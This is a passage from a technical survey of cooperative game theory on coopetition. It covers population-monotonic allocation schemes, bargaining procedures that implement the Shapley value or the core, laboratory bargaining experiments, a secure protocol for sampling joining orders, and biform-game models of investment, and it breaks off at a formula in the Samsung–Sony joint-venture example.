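It can fail with four players, as they show with a game whose first three players appeared earlier as an example of a negative dividend. Single players earn nothing. Players 1 and 2 together earn 2, as do players 1 and 3. Players 1 and 4 earn nothing, and every other pair earns 1. Players 1, 2 and 3 together earn 4, every other group of three earns 3, and all four players earn 6.

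| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added value, players 1–3 only | 3 | 2 | 2 | – |
| Tau-value, players 1–3 only | 12/7 | 8/7 | 8/7 | – |
| Added value, all four | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Tau-value, all four | 18/11 | 18/11 | 18/11 | 12/11 |

Player 1's payment falls from about 1.71 to 1.64 when player 4 joins. Its added value is 3 in both cases, but the others' added values rise, so the fraction of each player's added value that the group can pay drops from 4/7 to 6/11. The Shapley value gives player 1 exactly 5/3 in both coalitions, because player 4 doesn't change what player 1 adds to any group.

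The tau-value is in the core here, both for the full game and for every subgame, so checking for stability wouldn't reveal that a member can lose when another joins. The same is true of a rule that Andreescu and Šunić construct. It finds the joining orders whose payments have the largest sum of squares and averages those payments. Under this rule, players 1 and 2 get 1 each on their own. When player 3 joins, the division becomes 3, 1/2 and 1/2, so player 2 loses half its payment.

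The nucleolus always picks a core division when there is one, but Sonmez (2014), in *Population-Monotonicity of the Nucleolus on a Class of Public Good Problems*, shows that it isn't population-monotonic either. In the counterexample, which is a supermodular game, single players earn nothing and every pair is worth 1. Players 2, 3 and 4 are worth 5 together, the other groups of three are worth 2, and all four players are worth 6. Before player 4 joins, the nucleolus gives players 1, 2 and 3 equal shares of 2/3. After player 4 joins, players 2, 3 and 4 get 11/6 each, and player 1's share falls to 1/2.

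The coalitions closest to leaving here are player 1 alone and the other three together. Player 1 adds 1 to the group of three, and the nucleolus splits that 1 between the two sides. Under the Shapley value, player 1's payment instead rises from 2/3 to 3/4. Player 1 adds 1 in every order where it isn't first, and it is first less often when there are more players.

For some kinds of supermodular game, the nucleolus does protect incumbents. Sonmez proves this for *airport games*, in which airlines share the cost of a runway long enough for the most demanding of them. The tau-value doesn't protect incumbents even in these games. Suppose four airlines need runways costing 1, 2, 11 and 15. Without the third airline, the others pay 0.40, 0.80 and 13.80 under the tau-value. When it joins, the first two airlines' fees rise to 0.44 and 0.88, even though the runway still costs 15 and more airlines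 are sharing that cost. Under the nucleolus, the first two pay 0.50 and 0.75 with or without the third airline, and the fourth airline's fee falls from 13.75 to 8.875 when the third joins.

A member that loses when another joins may still have to accept the newcomer. In the tau-value example, player 1 would prefer a coalition with only players 2 and 3, but both of them gain from player 4's arrival and player 1 earns nothing alone. Andreescu and Šunić expect player 1 to join "however grudgingly", and warn that it might then try to undermine the coalition and get player 4 excluded. This seems a real danger in coopetition, where members remain rivals and have many chances to obstruct one another.

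### Veto players and markets for gloves

A game that is not supermodular may have no population-monotonic scheme. *Assignment games with population monotonic allocation schemes* (Solymosi, 2022) restates Sprumont's result on exactly which games have one. A *veto player* is one without whom a coalition is worth nothing, like the professor who holds all the black cards. A game has a population-monotonic scheme if and only if subtracting what each player earns alone leaves a sum of monotone games that each have a veto player.

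In a monotone game with a veto player, a scheme can pay that player everything. The veto player's payment never falls as the coalition grows, and everyone else always gets zero. Adding such schemes gives a scheme for the sum of the games. Conversely, any game with a scheme is a sum of monotone games with veto players, one for each player. In each player's game, a coalition is worth whatever the scheme pays that player there, or zero if the player is absent.

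Paying the professor everything meets the definition, but students have no reason to join on those terms. More generous core divisions may be impossible under any scheme. In Solymosi's example, player 1 is a veto player who is worth 2 with player 2, 3 with player 3 and 4 with player 4. Adding player 2 to either of the last two pairs adds no value, players 1, 3 and 4 are worth 5 together, and all four are worth 8. The division that gives players 1 through 4 payments of 1, 2, 2 and 3, in that order, is in the core. It gives players 1 and 3 exactly their worth as a pair, so a scheme ending in this division must already pay them 1 and 2 when they are alone together. It must likewise pay players 1 and 4 their 1 and 3. Since no member can lose when another joins, players 1, 3 and 4 would then need at least 6 as a coalition, but they have only 5.

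Norde and Reijnierse (2000), in *A Dual Description of the Class of Games*, give a test for whether a scheme exists, which extends the idea of players who split their time among coalitions. For four players, one of its conditions is

v(123) + v(234) ≥ v(12) + v(23) + v(34)

where v(12) is the worth of players 1 and 2, and so on. Suppose each of the three pairs on the right works for one hour. The players could instead work one hour as 1, 2 and 3 and another as 2, 3 and 4. Everyone would work as long as before, and each hour would be in a larger group that includes their old partner. If payments never fall as coalitions grow, no one earns less, so the total can't fall either. In the core's version of this test, everyone moves to the grand coalition, whereas here they can move to any larger coalition. Norde and Reijnierse prove that a game has a scheme exactly when it passes every test of this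 kind. For four players, 60 inequalities are enough.

Glove markets with at least two owners on each side fail the test. Suppose two players each own a left glove, two each own a right glove, and a matching pair sells for 1. Together the four players can earn 2, and giving each a half is a core division. Every subgame also has a non-empty core. But in a coalition of three, one player owns the only glove of its kind, and the only core division gives that player the whole 1. *On the existence of population monotonic allocation schemes* (Moretti, 2023) uses this to show that no scheme exists. Each of the four players is the scarce one in some coalition of three, so each would need at least 1 in the grand coalition, which adds up to 4 when only 2 is available. Any larger market of this kind contains these four players, so it has no scheme either.

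Sprumont proved the same for *assignment markets*, where buyers and sellers trade in pairs and each pair has its own gain from trade. No scheme exists if there are two buyers who could each trade profitably with either of two sellers. The inequality above proves this. Let players 1 and 3 be the buyers and 2 and 4 the sellers, numbered so that the trade between 2 and 3 has the smallest gain of the four possible trades. Players 1, 2 and 3 have only one seller among them, so they can make just one trade, and the best is between 1 and 2. Similarly, players 2, 3 and 4 do best if 3 trades with 4. The left-hand side is therefore v(12) + v(34), which is less than the right-hand side by v(23).

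Solymosi shows that an assignment market has a sharing scheme in which no member loses when another joins only if it splits into separate markets, each of which either has one indispensable trader or is dominated by one buyer–seller pair. In most markets, then, newcomers will sometimes hurt incumbents on their own side, and no stable way of sharing can prevent it. Coopetition between firms that sell similar things faces the same problem, even when adding a firm increases the total surplus.

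### Protecting positions instead of players

Izquierdo and colleagues propose a weaker requirement that glove markets can meet. It applies the Lorenz criterion to the incumbents as a group instead of tracking each one. When someone joins, the lowest payment among the incumbents must not fall, neither must the sum of the two lowest, and so on up to their total. The players who receive the lowest payments can change. The condition on the total is enough to keep every division in the core.

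In a three-player coalition in the glove market, the player with the scarce glove gets 1 and the other two get nothing. When the fourth player joins, everyone gets a half. Among the three incumbents, the lowest payment rises from 0 to a half, the sum of the two lowest rises from 0 to 1, and the sum of all three rises from 1 to 1.5. The requirement holds, although the player who held the scarce glove loses half of its income. Izquierdo and colleagues prove that a scheme of this kind can support every core division of every glove market.

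They also prove that every assignment market with up to five traders has such a scheme, and give an example with six traders that has none. In the example, two buyers can trade with four sellers, two of whom have better goods. When only the two weaker sellers are present, the two lowest payments in the coalition sum to 1 in every core division. When the better sellers join, both weaker sellers get nothing, so this sum falls to zero.

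Lorenz monotonicity makes sense for a society that cares how its poorest members fare, whoever they are. It is much less useful to a firm deciding whether to admit a competitor, because that firm could still lose.

### Admitting members to an insurance pool

Countries that pool their hurricane and earthquake risk can reduce its total cost by admitting another country, but the existing members may end up paying for part of the newcomer's exposure. In *Designing entry-monotone risk-sharing pools*, Blier-Wong and Lauzier (2026) cite the Caribbean Catastrophe Risk Insurance Facility as an example of how complicated admission can be. The facility has expanded in stages and keeps groups of members legally separate.

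A pool can be modelled as a coalition whose worth is the cost it saves its members. If the members are averse to risk, every subgame provably has a non-empty core. But these games are rarely supermodular, so a population-monotonic scheme may not exist, and the Shapley value and the nucleolus can both leave existing members worse off when another joins. *The Monoclus of a Coalitional Game* describes four rules that produce a population-monotonic scheme whenever a game has one, but using such rules may require knowing the worth of every possible coalition, including those with countries that have not yet applied.

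Blier-Wong and Lauzier look for rules that a pool can write into its founding contract without knowing who will join. The simplest rule gives each member a fixed weight, such as its expected loss, and divides the pool's cost in proportion to these weights. Under this rule, existing members never pay more when someone joins if and only if the pool's cost per unit of weight never rises as members join.

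For example, suppose two countries have expected losses of $10 million and $30 million, and their pool costs $60 million, including the cost of bearing the risk. If they split this in proportion to expected losses, they pay $15 million and $45 million. A third country has an expected loss of $20 million and would pay $40 million alone. If the pool of three costs at most $90 million, neither incumbent pays more. If it costs $96 million, admitting the third country still saves $4 million overall, but the incumbents' payments rise to $16 million and $48 million, while the newcomer pays $32 million. Charging the newcomer between $36 million and $40 million would leave nobody worse off, but the payments would no longer be proportional to expected losses.

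The other rule sets payments using the prices at which the pool's members would trade risks in a market. Each rule protects existing members in some pools where the other does not, so the choice between them depends on how the members' losses are related.

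## Reaching the agreement: bargaining, adjustment and experiments

The founders of an insurance pool can write a sharing rule into their contract, but they must first agree on one, and a coalition game does not specify how they bargain.

In 1953 John Nash suggested filling this gap by specifying the moves of a negotiation and working out how players would use them. Game theorists call this work the *Nash program*. In the procedures below, everyone knows what each coalition is worth, and players can only make offers or demands and accept or refuse them. Agreements are still binding. In equilibrium, no player could gain at any point in the negotiation by departing from their own plan.

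### Stating a price in turn

Eyal Winter analysed a negotiation based on demands in *The demand commitment bargaining and snowballing cooperation* (1994). A one-round version works as follows:

- A randomly chosen player states how much it wants for joining a coalition, then picks the next speaker.
- Each later speaker also states a demand. If it and some of the earlier speakers are worth enough together to cover all their demands, they form a coalition, collect what they asked for and leave. The others carry on.
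- If the last speaker's demand doesn't fit any coalition, everyone who remains gets what they earn alone.

Suppose the three firms earn 115 together and speak in the order 1, 2, 3. Firm 3 speaks last and will accept 20, which is what it earns alone. Firm 2 can therefore demand 46, the rest of the 66 that firms 2 and 3 could earn as a pair. Firm 1 can demand its added value of 49, which is 115 minus 66. If it asked for more, the other two would earn more by leaving it out.

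Each firm demands what it would add to the firms that have yet to speak, so the first speaker gets what it would add by joining last. A speaker earns the same whichever firm it picks to speak next, so we can assume it picks at random. The average payoffs are then the Shapley value, but each negotiation ends at a corner of the core, and the last speaker gains nothing. These demands leave firm 3 indifferent between joining and staying alone. Winter's theorem handles such ties by assuming a smallest unit of money, and the payoffs approach the Shapley value as that unit shrinks to zero.

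The theorem requires the game to be supermodular. If z is 100, firm 1's added value is only 34. If firm 2 still demands 46, firm 3 would get 20 in the grand coalition but 35 by dropping firm 2 and pairing with firm 1. In a supermodular game, the last speaker can't gain by dropping someone, because the players it keeps add no more to the smaller coalition than they demanded.

Without supermodularity, the procedure can also end in a partial coalition. Suppose the job earns 1 if any two of three players do it, and 1.2 if all three do. The first speaker demands a half, and the second joins at once for the other half. The second speaker wouldn't gain by waiting, because they would have to demand less than the first to attract the third. The third player gets nothing, and the group misses the extra 0.2.

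### Bidding for the right to propose

In 1996, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published a bargaining procedure based on offers. In its simplest version, a randomly chosen player offers each of the others a payment for joining the grand coalition. If they all accept, the proposer keeps the rest of what the coalition earns. If anyone refuses, the proposer drops out with what it earns alone, and the others start again.

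In equilibrium, the proposer keeps its added value and offers the other firms their Shapley values in the game without the proposer. At z = 115, firm 1 would keep 49 and offer 30.5 to firm 2 and 35.5 to firm 3. Each firm's average payoff over the three possible proposers is again its Shapley value, but its actual payoff depends heavily on who happens to propose. Firm 3 gets 75 if it proposes and about half that otherwise.

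David Pérez-Castrillo and David Wettstein removed this luck in *Bidding for the surplus* (2001) by having players bid for the right to propose. Each player offers a payment to every other player. Its net bid is the total it offers minus the total the others offer it. The player with the highest net bid pays what it offered and then makes a proposal as before. If anyone refuses it, the proposer drops out and the others keep its payments.

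Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of choosing a proposer through a bidding procedure*, describe the equilibrium bids. Each player bids the amount by which its presence raises the other player's Shapley value. For the three firms at z = 115, the bids are:

| Bidder | To firm 1 | To firm 2 | To firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | – | 0 | 12 |
| Firm 2 | 0 | – | 15.5 |
| Firm 3 | 12 | 15.5 | – |

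Each firm bids as much in total to the others as they bid to it, so all three net bids are zero and a random draw picks the proposer. If firm 3 is drawn, it pays 27.5 in bids, offers firms 1 and 2 the 25 and 15 they earn alone, and keeps 47.5. This is its Shapley value, which it would also get if another firm were drawn.

This procedure works even if the game isn't supermodular, as long as each player adds at least as much to a coalition as it earns alone. But if the game is supermodular, no equilibrium bid is negative, because under the Shapley value no member loses when another joins. At z = 103, by contrast, firm 2's arrival lowers firm 1's payoff by 4, so firm 2 bids −4, and firm 1 would have to pay firm 2 if firm 2 won. Supermodularity also guarantees that the resulting division is in the core, whereas at z = 91 firms 2 and 3 would earn more on their own as a pair.

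In equilibrium, the grand coalition forms without delay if every player adds strictly more than it earns alone. A player that adds no more than it earns alone may have its proposal refused, but the refusal does not reduce the group's total surplus.

### Offers and counteroffers

In many negotiations, a party that refuses an offer makes the next one. Ray and Vohra (2013), in *Coalition Formation*, list a 1993 model by Kalyan Chatterjee, Bhaskar Dutta, Debraj Ray and Kunal Sengupta among the early applications of such bargaining to coalitions. In the model, a proposer names a coalition that includes itself and proposes how to divide the coalition's worth. The other members answer in turn. If all accept, they leave with their shares and the remaining players continue. The first to refuse becomes the next proposer, but delay reduces the value of every later payoff.

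Suppose each round of delay reduces the value of payoffs by 10 percent. At z = 115, there is an equilibrium in which the first proposer keeps 41.1 and offers the other two firms 37 each. A firm that refused could keep 41.1 in the next round, which is worth 37 now. As the loss from delay shrinks, the shares approach an equal split of 38.3 each. Firm 3 does not get a larger share for its two partnerships, because no single firm or pair earns more than 38.3 per member, so threats to leave are not credible.

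This limit is the Dutta–Ray division, the most equal one in the core. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that this connection holds whenever every player's contribution strictly rises as the coalition grows. If the players are patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which at least one choice of first proposer leads to the grand coalition. The grand coalition's division approaches the Dutta–Ray division as the players become more patient.

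With a different first proposer, bargaining can end in a partial coalition, even in a supermodular game. Suppose again that firm 1 has an extra 30 of its own, so that it earns 55 alone and the three firms earn 145 together. If firm 2 proposes first, it offers 49.5 to firm 1 and 45.2 to firm 3, and both accept. If firm 1 proposes first, it would have to offer the others 45.2 each and keep only 54.5, so it leaves and earns 55 alone. Firms 2 and 3 then share 66. The group loses the 24 that firm 1's link with firm 3 would have generated, while firm 1 gains only 0.5.

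The loss is permanent only if firm 1 can't come back. Ray and Vohra conclude that inefficient outcomes are common when agreements bind forever, and that renegotiation can eliminate them if coalitions don't affect outsiders. Here, the two sides could later merge and share the missing 24.

Players may also delay on purpose. Suppose any two of players 2, 3 and 4 earn 100 as a pair, player 1 earns 50 with any one of them, and a larger group earns only what it can by splitting into such pairs. If player 1 must propose first, the best offer the others would accept leaves it with about 8. It does better to make an offer someone will refuse. Two of the others then form a pair and leave, and player 1 can bargain with the remaining player, who no longer has a better partner. Even after the delay, this is worth at least 19 to player 1. This game isn't supermodular, since players 2, 3 and 4 compete for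 one another as partners.

All three procedures can lead the three firms to the grand coalition at z = 115, but they divide the 115 differently. Winter's procedure gives a corner of the core, bidding gives the Shapley value, and counteroffers give nearly equal shares. Predicting the division therefore requires knowing the rules of the negotiation as well as the coalition worths.

Other procedures allow more of the core divisions as outcomes. Serrano describes one by Motty Perry and Philip Reny in which anyone can speak at any moment, so no fixed order favours a particular player. If the game and all its subgames have non-empty cores, a class of equilibria of this procedure produces exactly the core divisions. Moldovanu and Winter (1994) present a bargaining model that always leads to a core division in supermodular games.

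### Adjusting demands without foresight

These equilibria require players to reason backwards from the end of a negotiation. Montero and Possajennikov (2022), in *“Greedy” Demand Adjustment in Cooperative Games*, study players who consider only the current round. In each round, one randomly chosen player finds the coalition that would leave it the most after the other members receive their demands, and changes its own demand to that amount. The coalition lasts for one round, and the process repeats.

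For example, suppose the three firms demand 55, 30 and 30 when z is 115. If firm 2 moves first, the most it can get is 36, by pairing with firm 3, so it raises its demand to 36. Firm 1 moves next. The most it can now get is 49, in the grand coalition, so it lowers its demand to 49. The demands of 49, 36 and 30 sum to 115 and are in the core, and no firm has reason to change its demand again.

The process can stop only when two conditions hold. First, no coalition can be worth more than its members demand in total; otherwise, one of them could ask for more. Second, every player must belong to some coalition that can meet all its members' demands; otherwise, that player would have to ask for less. Game theorists call a list of demands that meets both conditions an *aspiration*. Montero and Possajennikov show that the process reaches an aspiration with probability 1 from any starting point.

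In a supermodular game, every aspiration is in the core. Under an aspiration, every player belongs to a tight coalition, one whose worth exactly equals its members' demands. The union of tight coalitions is also tight, as in the earlier argument about the corners of the core. The grand coalition is the union of all these coalitions, so it can meet everyone's demands exactly, and those demands are in the core.

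In other games, the process can stop outside the core. Suppose two players own right gloves, three own left gloves, and a pair sells for 1. The only division in the core gives 1 to each owner of a right glove and nothing to the others. But the process stops if everyone demands a half. The demands then sum to 2.5, although the five players can earn only 2, and one owner of a left glove goes without a partner in each round. That player doesn't lower its demand, because when its turn comes it can always find a partner while asking for a half.

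Montero and Possajennikov also let players make occasional mistakes, usually by asking for too much. In superadditive three-player games with a non-empty core, the process spends almost all its time in the core as mistakes become rare. If the core is empty, the players end up demanding amounts that each can get without depending on any particular partner. In the job game, for example, each demands a half.

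Players in a supermodular partnership can find a stable division without planning ahead. But the adjustment process doesn't favour any particular core division, and it assumes that players know one another's demands and can form a new coalition in every round. The last assumption may not hold for two firms deciding whether to build a joint factory, because they may have only one chance to agree.

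### Bargaining in the laboratory

In theory, Winter's procedure and the Hart–Mas-Colell procedure both always produce the grand coalition in a strictly supermodular game. Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues (2022), in *An experiment on the Nash program*, tested this with 176 students at Osaka University, of whom 96 used Winter's procedure and 80 used the other. Groups of four played four supermodular games, twice each, with new partners and roles every time:

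- In game 1, the players earn 0, 5, 5 and 10 alone, 20 or 25 in pairs, 50 or 60 in threes, and 100 together.
- In game 2, player 1 adds nothing to any coalition, and the other three earn 100 together.
- Game 3 is the sum of the first two games.
- Game 4 doubles the payoffs of game 1.

The grand coalition formed in only 40 percent of groups under Winter's procedure and 62 percent under Hart and Mas-Colell's, counting a coalition of the three productive players in game 2 as complete. So many groups did not form the full coalition, even though each new member added more than the last.

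Under Winter's procedure, groups failed to form the grand coalition mainly because players formed a smaller one before the fourth player had made a demand. In game 3, only six of 48 groups formed the grand coalition. In 27 groups, players 2, 3 and 4 settled for 160 without player 1, who would have added another 40. They may have found this safer than waiting, since a final demand that was too high could have left everyone with only their solo earnings.

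When the grand coalition did form under Winter's procedure, average payoffs in games 1, 3 and 4 were not significantly different from the Shapley value. This supports the Shapley value less than it appears to, because in games 1 and 4 that value is fairly close to an equal split, and the result for game 3 rests on those six groups. Under the Hart–Mas-Colell procedure, payoffs were closer to an equal split and differed significantly from the Shapley value for at least three of the four players in every game. Proposers also seemed reluctant to offer a zero payoff to the player who added no value.

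Bidding for the right to propose made full cooperation less common. In the other 2022 experiment, with 164 students and the same games, 97 of 168 groups formed the grand coalition of all four players when the proposer was chosen at random, but only 67 of 160 did with bidding. The differences within single games were not statistically significant, but the groups that used bidding earned significantly less in games 3 and 4. Chessa and colleagues found that proposers who had won the bidding claimed on average 38 percent more than their Shapley value, about twice the excess that random proposers claimed, and that the other players rejected such proposals more often. The winners may have felt entitled to more, or the greediest players may have bid the most. Among groups that formed the grand coalition, 45 of the 97 with a random proposer and 27 of the 67 with bidding split the money exactly equally.

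Freer negotiation worked better. In *An experimental Nash program*, Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) had 344 new students play the same games with no fixed order of moves. Players could make and revise offers or demands at any time for five to six minutes, and some could also chat. The counts from all these sessions give the following rates:

| Procedure | Groups | Share forming the grand coalition |
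|---|---|---|
| Demands in turn (Winter) | 192 | 40% |
| Demands at any time | 176 | 70% |
| Demands at any time, with chat | 168 | 76% |
| Offers in turn (Hart and Mas-Colell) | 160 | 62% |
| Offers at any time | 176 | 69% |
| Offers at any time, with chat | 168 | 79% |

The gain was large for demands but smaller for offers, where it was statistically clear only in games 1 and 3. Chessa and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to players being free to keep adjusting their offers and demands. In the fixed procedures, one excessive demand or hasty refusal could rule out the grand coalition for good. Chat also led to more equal splits.

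All of these games are supermodular, so they can't show whether supermodularity itself helps. An experiment at Nanjing Audit University provides a better comparison. Leng, in *An Experimental Implementation of the Core*, had 630 students bargain in groups of three over a total of 150, with solo earnings of zero. The pairs' worths varied, and with them the size of the core:

| Core | Worths of the three pairs | Grand coalition formed | Worths in a second version | Grand coalition formed |
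|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 140, 100, 90 | 14% | 140, 120, 70 | 7% |
| One division | 130, 90, 80 | 43% | 130, 110, 60 | 25% |
| Small | 130, 80, 60 | 76% | 130, 100, 40 | 41% |
| Large | 90, 50, 40 | 90% | 90, 70, 20 | 90% |

Only the game with pairs worth 90, 50 and 40 is supermodular, because its two largest pair surpluses sum to 140, less than the total surplus of 150. In the second version they sum to 160, so it narrowly fails to be supermodular. The grand coalition formed equally often in both. The important condition seems to be a large core, which supermodular games always have and other games can have too.

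The Shapley value may also be a poor predictor in the supermodular game. It would give the players 60, 55 and 35, but in the grand coalition they averaged 51, 51 and 48, and the most common agreement was an equal split. When the core contained only the division of 70, 60 and 20, the averages were 66, 61 and 24. Lu and Stancsics (2024), in *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining*, found a similar pattern in another three-player experiment. Players with more bargaining power earned more only if they could credibly threaten to leave someone out, and even then the payoffs were less unequal than the nucleolus predicts. Such threats are weak in a supermodular game, so players can more easily settle on equal shares.

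These results come from experiments in which students bargained for small sums and all knew the value of each coalition. Companies would have more at stake and more time to negotiate, but they would also have to agree on those values.

### Dividing without a trusted party

Players who agree to use the Shapley value may still have trouble applying it. If the group is so large that the value has to be estimated from a sample of joining orders, whoever draws the sample could favour some members over others.

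In 1994, Gilad Zlotkin and Jeffrey Rosenschein proposed a way to draw a random order without a trusted party. Each player picks a random order and publishes a *commitment* to it, which hides the order from the others and prevents the player from changing it. The players then open their commitments and combine their orders into the final one. The result is random if at least one player is honest and everyone opens their commitment at the same moment.

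Players who can wait for others to reveal their orders can cheat. Suppose firms 1 and 2 collude against firm 3. They see firm 3's order first and work out that it will join last and receive 75. Firm 1 could then refuse to open its commitment, which might change the result so that firm 3 joins first and gets 20. Everyone can see the refusal, but by then it has already compromised that draw.

Chan, Kuang and Xue (2024), in *Game-Theoretically Secure Distributed Protocols for Fair Allocation in Coalitional Games*, limit the damage by drawing many orders and paying each player its average contribution. They guarantee that an honest player gets at least a fraction 1 − ε of its Shapley value with probability at least 1 − δ, even if all the others collude. The number of orders this requires depends on how often the colluders refuse to open a commitment, C, and on the ratio Γ of a player's largest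 possible contribution to its Shapley value, using the player for whom this ratio is highest. If C is known in advance, the number of orders grows no faster than

(Γ / ε²) × ln(1/δ) + C × Γ / ε

The first term covers bad luck in the draws, and the second covers cheating. In the three-firm example, one refusal can cost firm 3 at most its largest contribution, 75, in one draw. Its Shapley value is 47.5, so Γ is about 1.58. Over 158 draws, one refusal lowers firm 3's expected average payment by less than 0.5, or about 1 percent of its Shapley value. This calculation already allows for colluders who wait for the draw where a refusal does the most harm.

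Supermodularity helps by keeping Γ small. If contributions are also never negative, Γ is at most n, the number of players, by the earlier argument about sampling. Chan and colleagues also tested whether drawing orders more carefully would help in supermodular games, where players in later places receive more. Their method fills the places one at a time, from worst to best, which gives an honest player better odds in each draw. But they prove that in some games it still needs about as many draws as the original method to protect against cheating.

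The guarantee holds even if nobody knows C in advance, because the players can see refusals and keep drawing until they have enough orders. This takes only slightly more draws, as long as the number of refusals is finite. The protocol requires secure commitments and a channel on which everyone sees the same messages. The players must also agree on what each coalition is worth, so the protocol doesn't protect against a member who misstates what it can contribute.

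## Competition inside the coalition: investment and the capture of value

Rivals who have agreed on how to divide their earnings may still earn less than they could have. So far, every coalition's worth has been a fixed number. In practice, it depends on the members' choices, such as how much capacity to build or which engineers to send, and members often make these choices knowing how they will share the proceeds.

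Suppose two firms split their joint earnings equally, and one of them can make an investment that costs 5 and raises those earnings by 8. The partnership would gain 3. But the investor would receive only 4 of the 8, for a net loss of 1, so it doesn't invest.

When both firms have such an opportunity, each gains 3 if both invest. But each is better off by 1 if it holds back, whatever the other does. An unequal split can fix this for only one of them, because a firm needs at least 62.5 percent of the proceeds to recover its costs. The firms could instead agree to split the cost as well as the proceeds, so each gains 1.5 from every investment. This requires a contract that a court can enforce, which is easier for a factory than for the talent of the engineers a firm assigns.

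When partners can choose how much to contribute, they usually contribute too little rather than nothing. Suppose each unit of effort adds 8 to joint earnings, and contributing *a* units costs a partner *a*²/2. Two partners would maximize their combined net gain, at 64, by contributing 8 units each. If they split the earnings equally, each contributes only 4 units and the net gain falls to 48. With four partners and an equal split, each contributes only 2. Bengt Holmström's 1982 analysis of teams explains why no division of the proceeds solves this. Each partner would need to receive the full 8 that an extra unit of effort adds, but the partners have only that 8 to divide among them.

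Even in a supermodular game, a firm may prefer an investment that creates less total value if it keeps more of the gain. Suppose firm 3, in a coalition of three, can spend 5 to raise the value of its link with firm 1 from 24 to 32. The game remains supermodular, but the Shapley value gives firm 3 only 4 of the extra 8, which is less than it spent. If it instead spends the 5 on something that earns it an extra 6 with or without partners, it keeps all 6. Firm 3 will therefore prefer the second project, although the first has a total net gain of 3 and the second only 1.

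Firm 3 would make the right choice if it received its added value, which rises by the full 8 when the link improves. But the three firms' added values sum to 170, so they can't all be paid this way.

### Choosing a game before dividing its proceeds

Brandenburger and Stuart combine the two branches of game theory to study such choices. In a *biform game*, players first choose their strategies independently, and these choices determine what every coalition is worth. The players then compete over how to divide the value, and the core shows how much each can get. They published the model in Management Science in 2007.

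When the core contains more than one division, players need some expectation of where in the range they will end up. The model gives each player a *confidence index*, α, between 0 and 1, and values the player's position at

α × (the most it can get in the core) + (1 − α) × (the least it can get in the core)

With these values as payoffs, the first stage becomes an ordinary non-cooperative game.

For example, firm 3 can get between 20 and 75 in the core when z is 115. Improving its link with firm 1 raises the maximum to 83 and leaves the minimum at 20, so firm 3 expects to gain 8α. The improvement costs 5, so firm 3 will invest only if α is above 5/8. Firm 1 would apply the same test to a similar investment of its own. The indices describe what each firm expects, and these expectations need not be consistent. Two overconfident firms might both invest, though at least one would be disappointed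 when they divided the proceeds.

A player may also spend money only to improve its bargaining position. In one of Brandenburger and Stuart's examples, a supplier can serve one of two manufacturers at a cost of 1. Buyers will pay 9 for the first manufacturer's product and 3 for the second's. The supplier can spend 1 to advertise its component, which raises what buyers will pay for the second product to 7 but leaves the first at 9.

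| | Total value, net of advertising | Least the supplier can get | Most the supplier can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advertising | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Advertising | 7 | 5 | 7 |

The first manufacturer gets the component either way, so the advertising doesn't increase the total value. But it makes the second manufacturer a stronger bidder, which guarantees the supplier a better price. The supplier will advertise unless its confidence index is 3/4 or higher.

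Brandenburger and Stuart relate this to the "Intel Inside" campaign, in which Intel paid part of computer makers' advertising costs if they displayed its logo. Intel had spent $500 million on it by 1993. IBM and Compaq left the campaign in 1994, and both had returned by 1997. If IBM was like the stronger manufacturer in the example, it might have left to make the campaign less effective.

The result depends on how the players divide the proceeds. Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed earlier two-stage models of this kind, which use the Shapley value or Nash's bargaining solution instead of the core. Under the Shapley value, the supplier would get 4.33 if it did not advertise and 4, after the cost of advertising, if it did. It would therefore not advertise, but a supplier that expected the midpoint of its core range would.

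### When self-interested choices are efficient

Brandenburger and Stuart prove that every equilibrium of a biform game maximises the total value if three conditions hold and the core is never empty:

- **Adding up:** whatever strategies the players choose, their added values sum to the worth of the grand coalition.
- **No externalities:** a player's choice doesn't affect what the others could earn without it.
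- **No coordination:** whether a player's change of strategy raises or lowers the total doesn't depend on the others' choices.

Under the adding-up condition, the core gives each player exactly its added value, which is the total minus what the others could earn without it. With no externalities, a player's strategy doesn't affect what the others could earn without it, so its gain from a new strategy equals the rise in the total. In equilibrium, therefore, no player can raise the total by changing its strategy alone. Under the no-coordination condition, joint changes can't raise it either, because switching players one at a time from any other set of strategies to their equilibrium strategies never lowers the total.

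The supplier's advertising breaks the adding-up condition, and another example breaks the condition on externalities. In that example, three firms each have one unit to sell, and two buyers would each pay 2 for one unit from any firm. The firms earn nothing because supply exceeds demand. If firm 1 runs negative advertising that lowers the value of its rivals' products to 1, it earns 1, but the total value falls from 4 to 3.

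In an example about technical standards, three firms can stay with an old technology and earn 2 each, or all move to a new one and earn 3 each. A firm that moves alone earns only 1, so the firms may fail to coordinate and all stay with the old technology, even though each receives its full added value.

The adding-up condition fails in every supermodular game that has a surplus. In a supermodular game, a player's added value is at least its contribution in any joining order. The contributions in any one order sum to v(N), so the added values sum to at least v(N). The added values sum to exactly v(N) only if every player adds as much when it joins last as when it joins first. Each player then adds only what it earns alone, so there is no surplus.

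Brandenburger and Stuart's result can't guarantee that supermodular partnerships will invest efficiently, though some may still do so, since the three conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The large core makes agreement easier, but it also leaves more of the return on an investment open to bargaining.

### Samsung and Sony's joint venture

Samsung and Sony sold competing televisions, but from 2004 to 2011 their joint venture, S-LCD, made display panels for both. Pant and Yu (2025) use this venture in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* to test a model of how much partners invest. The model starts from a map of who depends on whom, drawn in *i\**, a modelling language that Yu developed for analysing organisations.

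The model converts the map into a matrix of numbers between 0 and 1. For each of a firm's goals, an analyst estimates a weight, w, for its importance, and a number, c, for how critical the partner is to achieving it. A sole provider has a c of 1, and each of n equally good providers has a c of 1/n. A goal that doesn't depend on the partner counts as zero. Firm i's dependence on firm j is then

D(i, j) = (sum of w × c over i's goals) / (sum of w over i's goals)

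Pant and Yu give Sony's need for panel-making capacity a weight of 0.5 and a criticality of 1, and its need for production expertise a weight of 0.4 and a criticality of 0.9. Sony's other goals have a total weight of 0.1 and don't depend on Samsung. Sony's dependence on Samsung is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.86. Samsung's dependence on Sony for capital, orders and brand is 0.64. The simulations use 0.8 for Sony and 0.6 for Samsung.

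The firms invest a₁ and a₂, and together create a value of

V = f(a₁) + f(a₂) + γ × √(a₁ × a₂)

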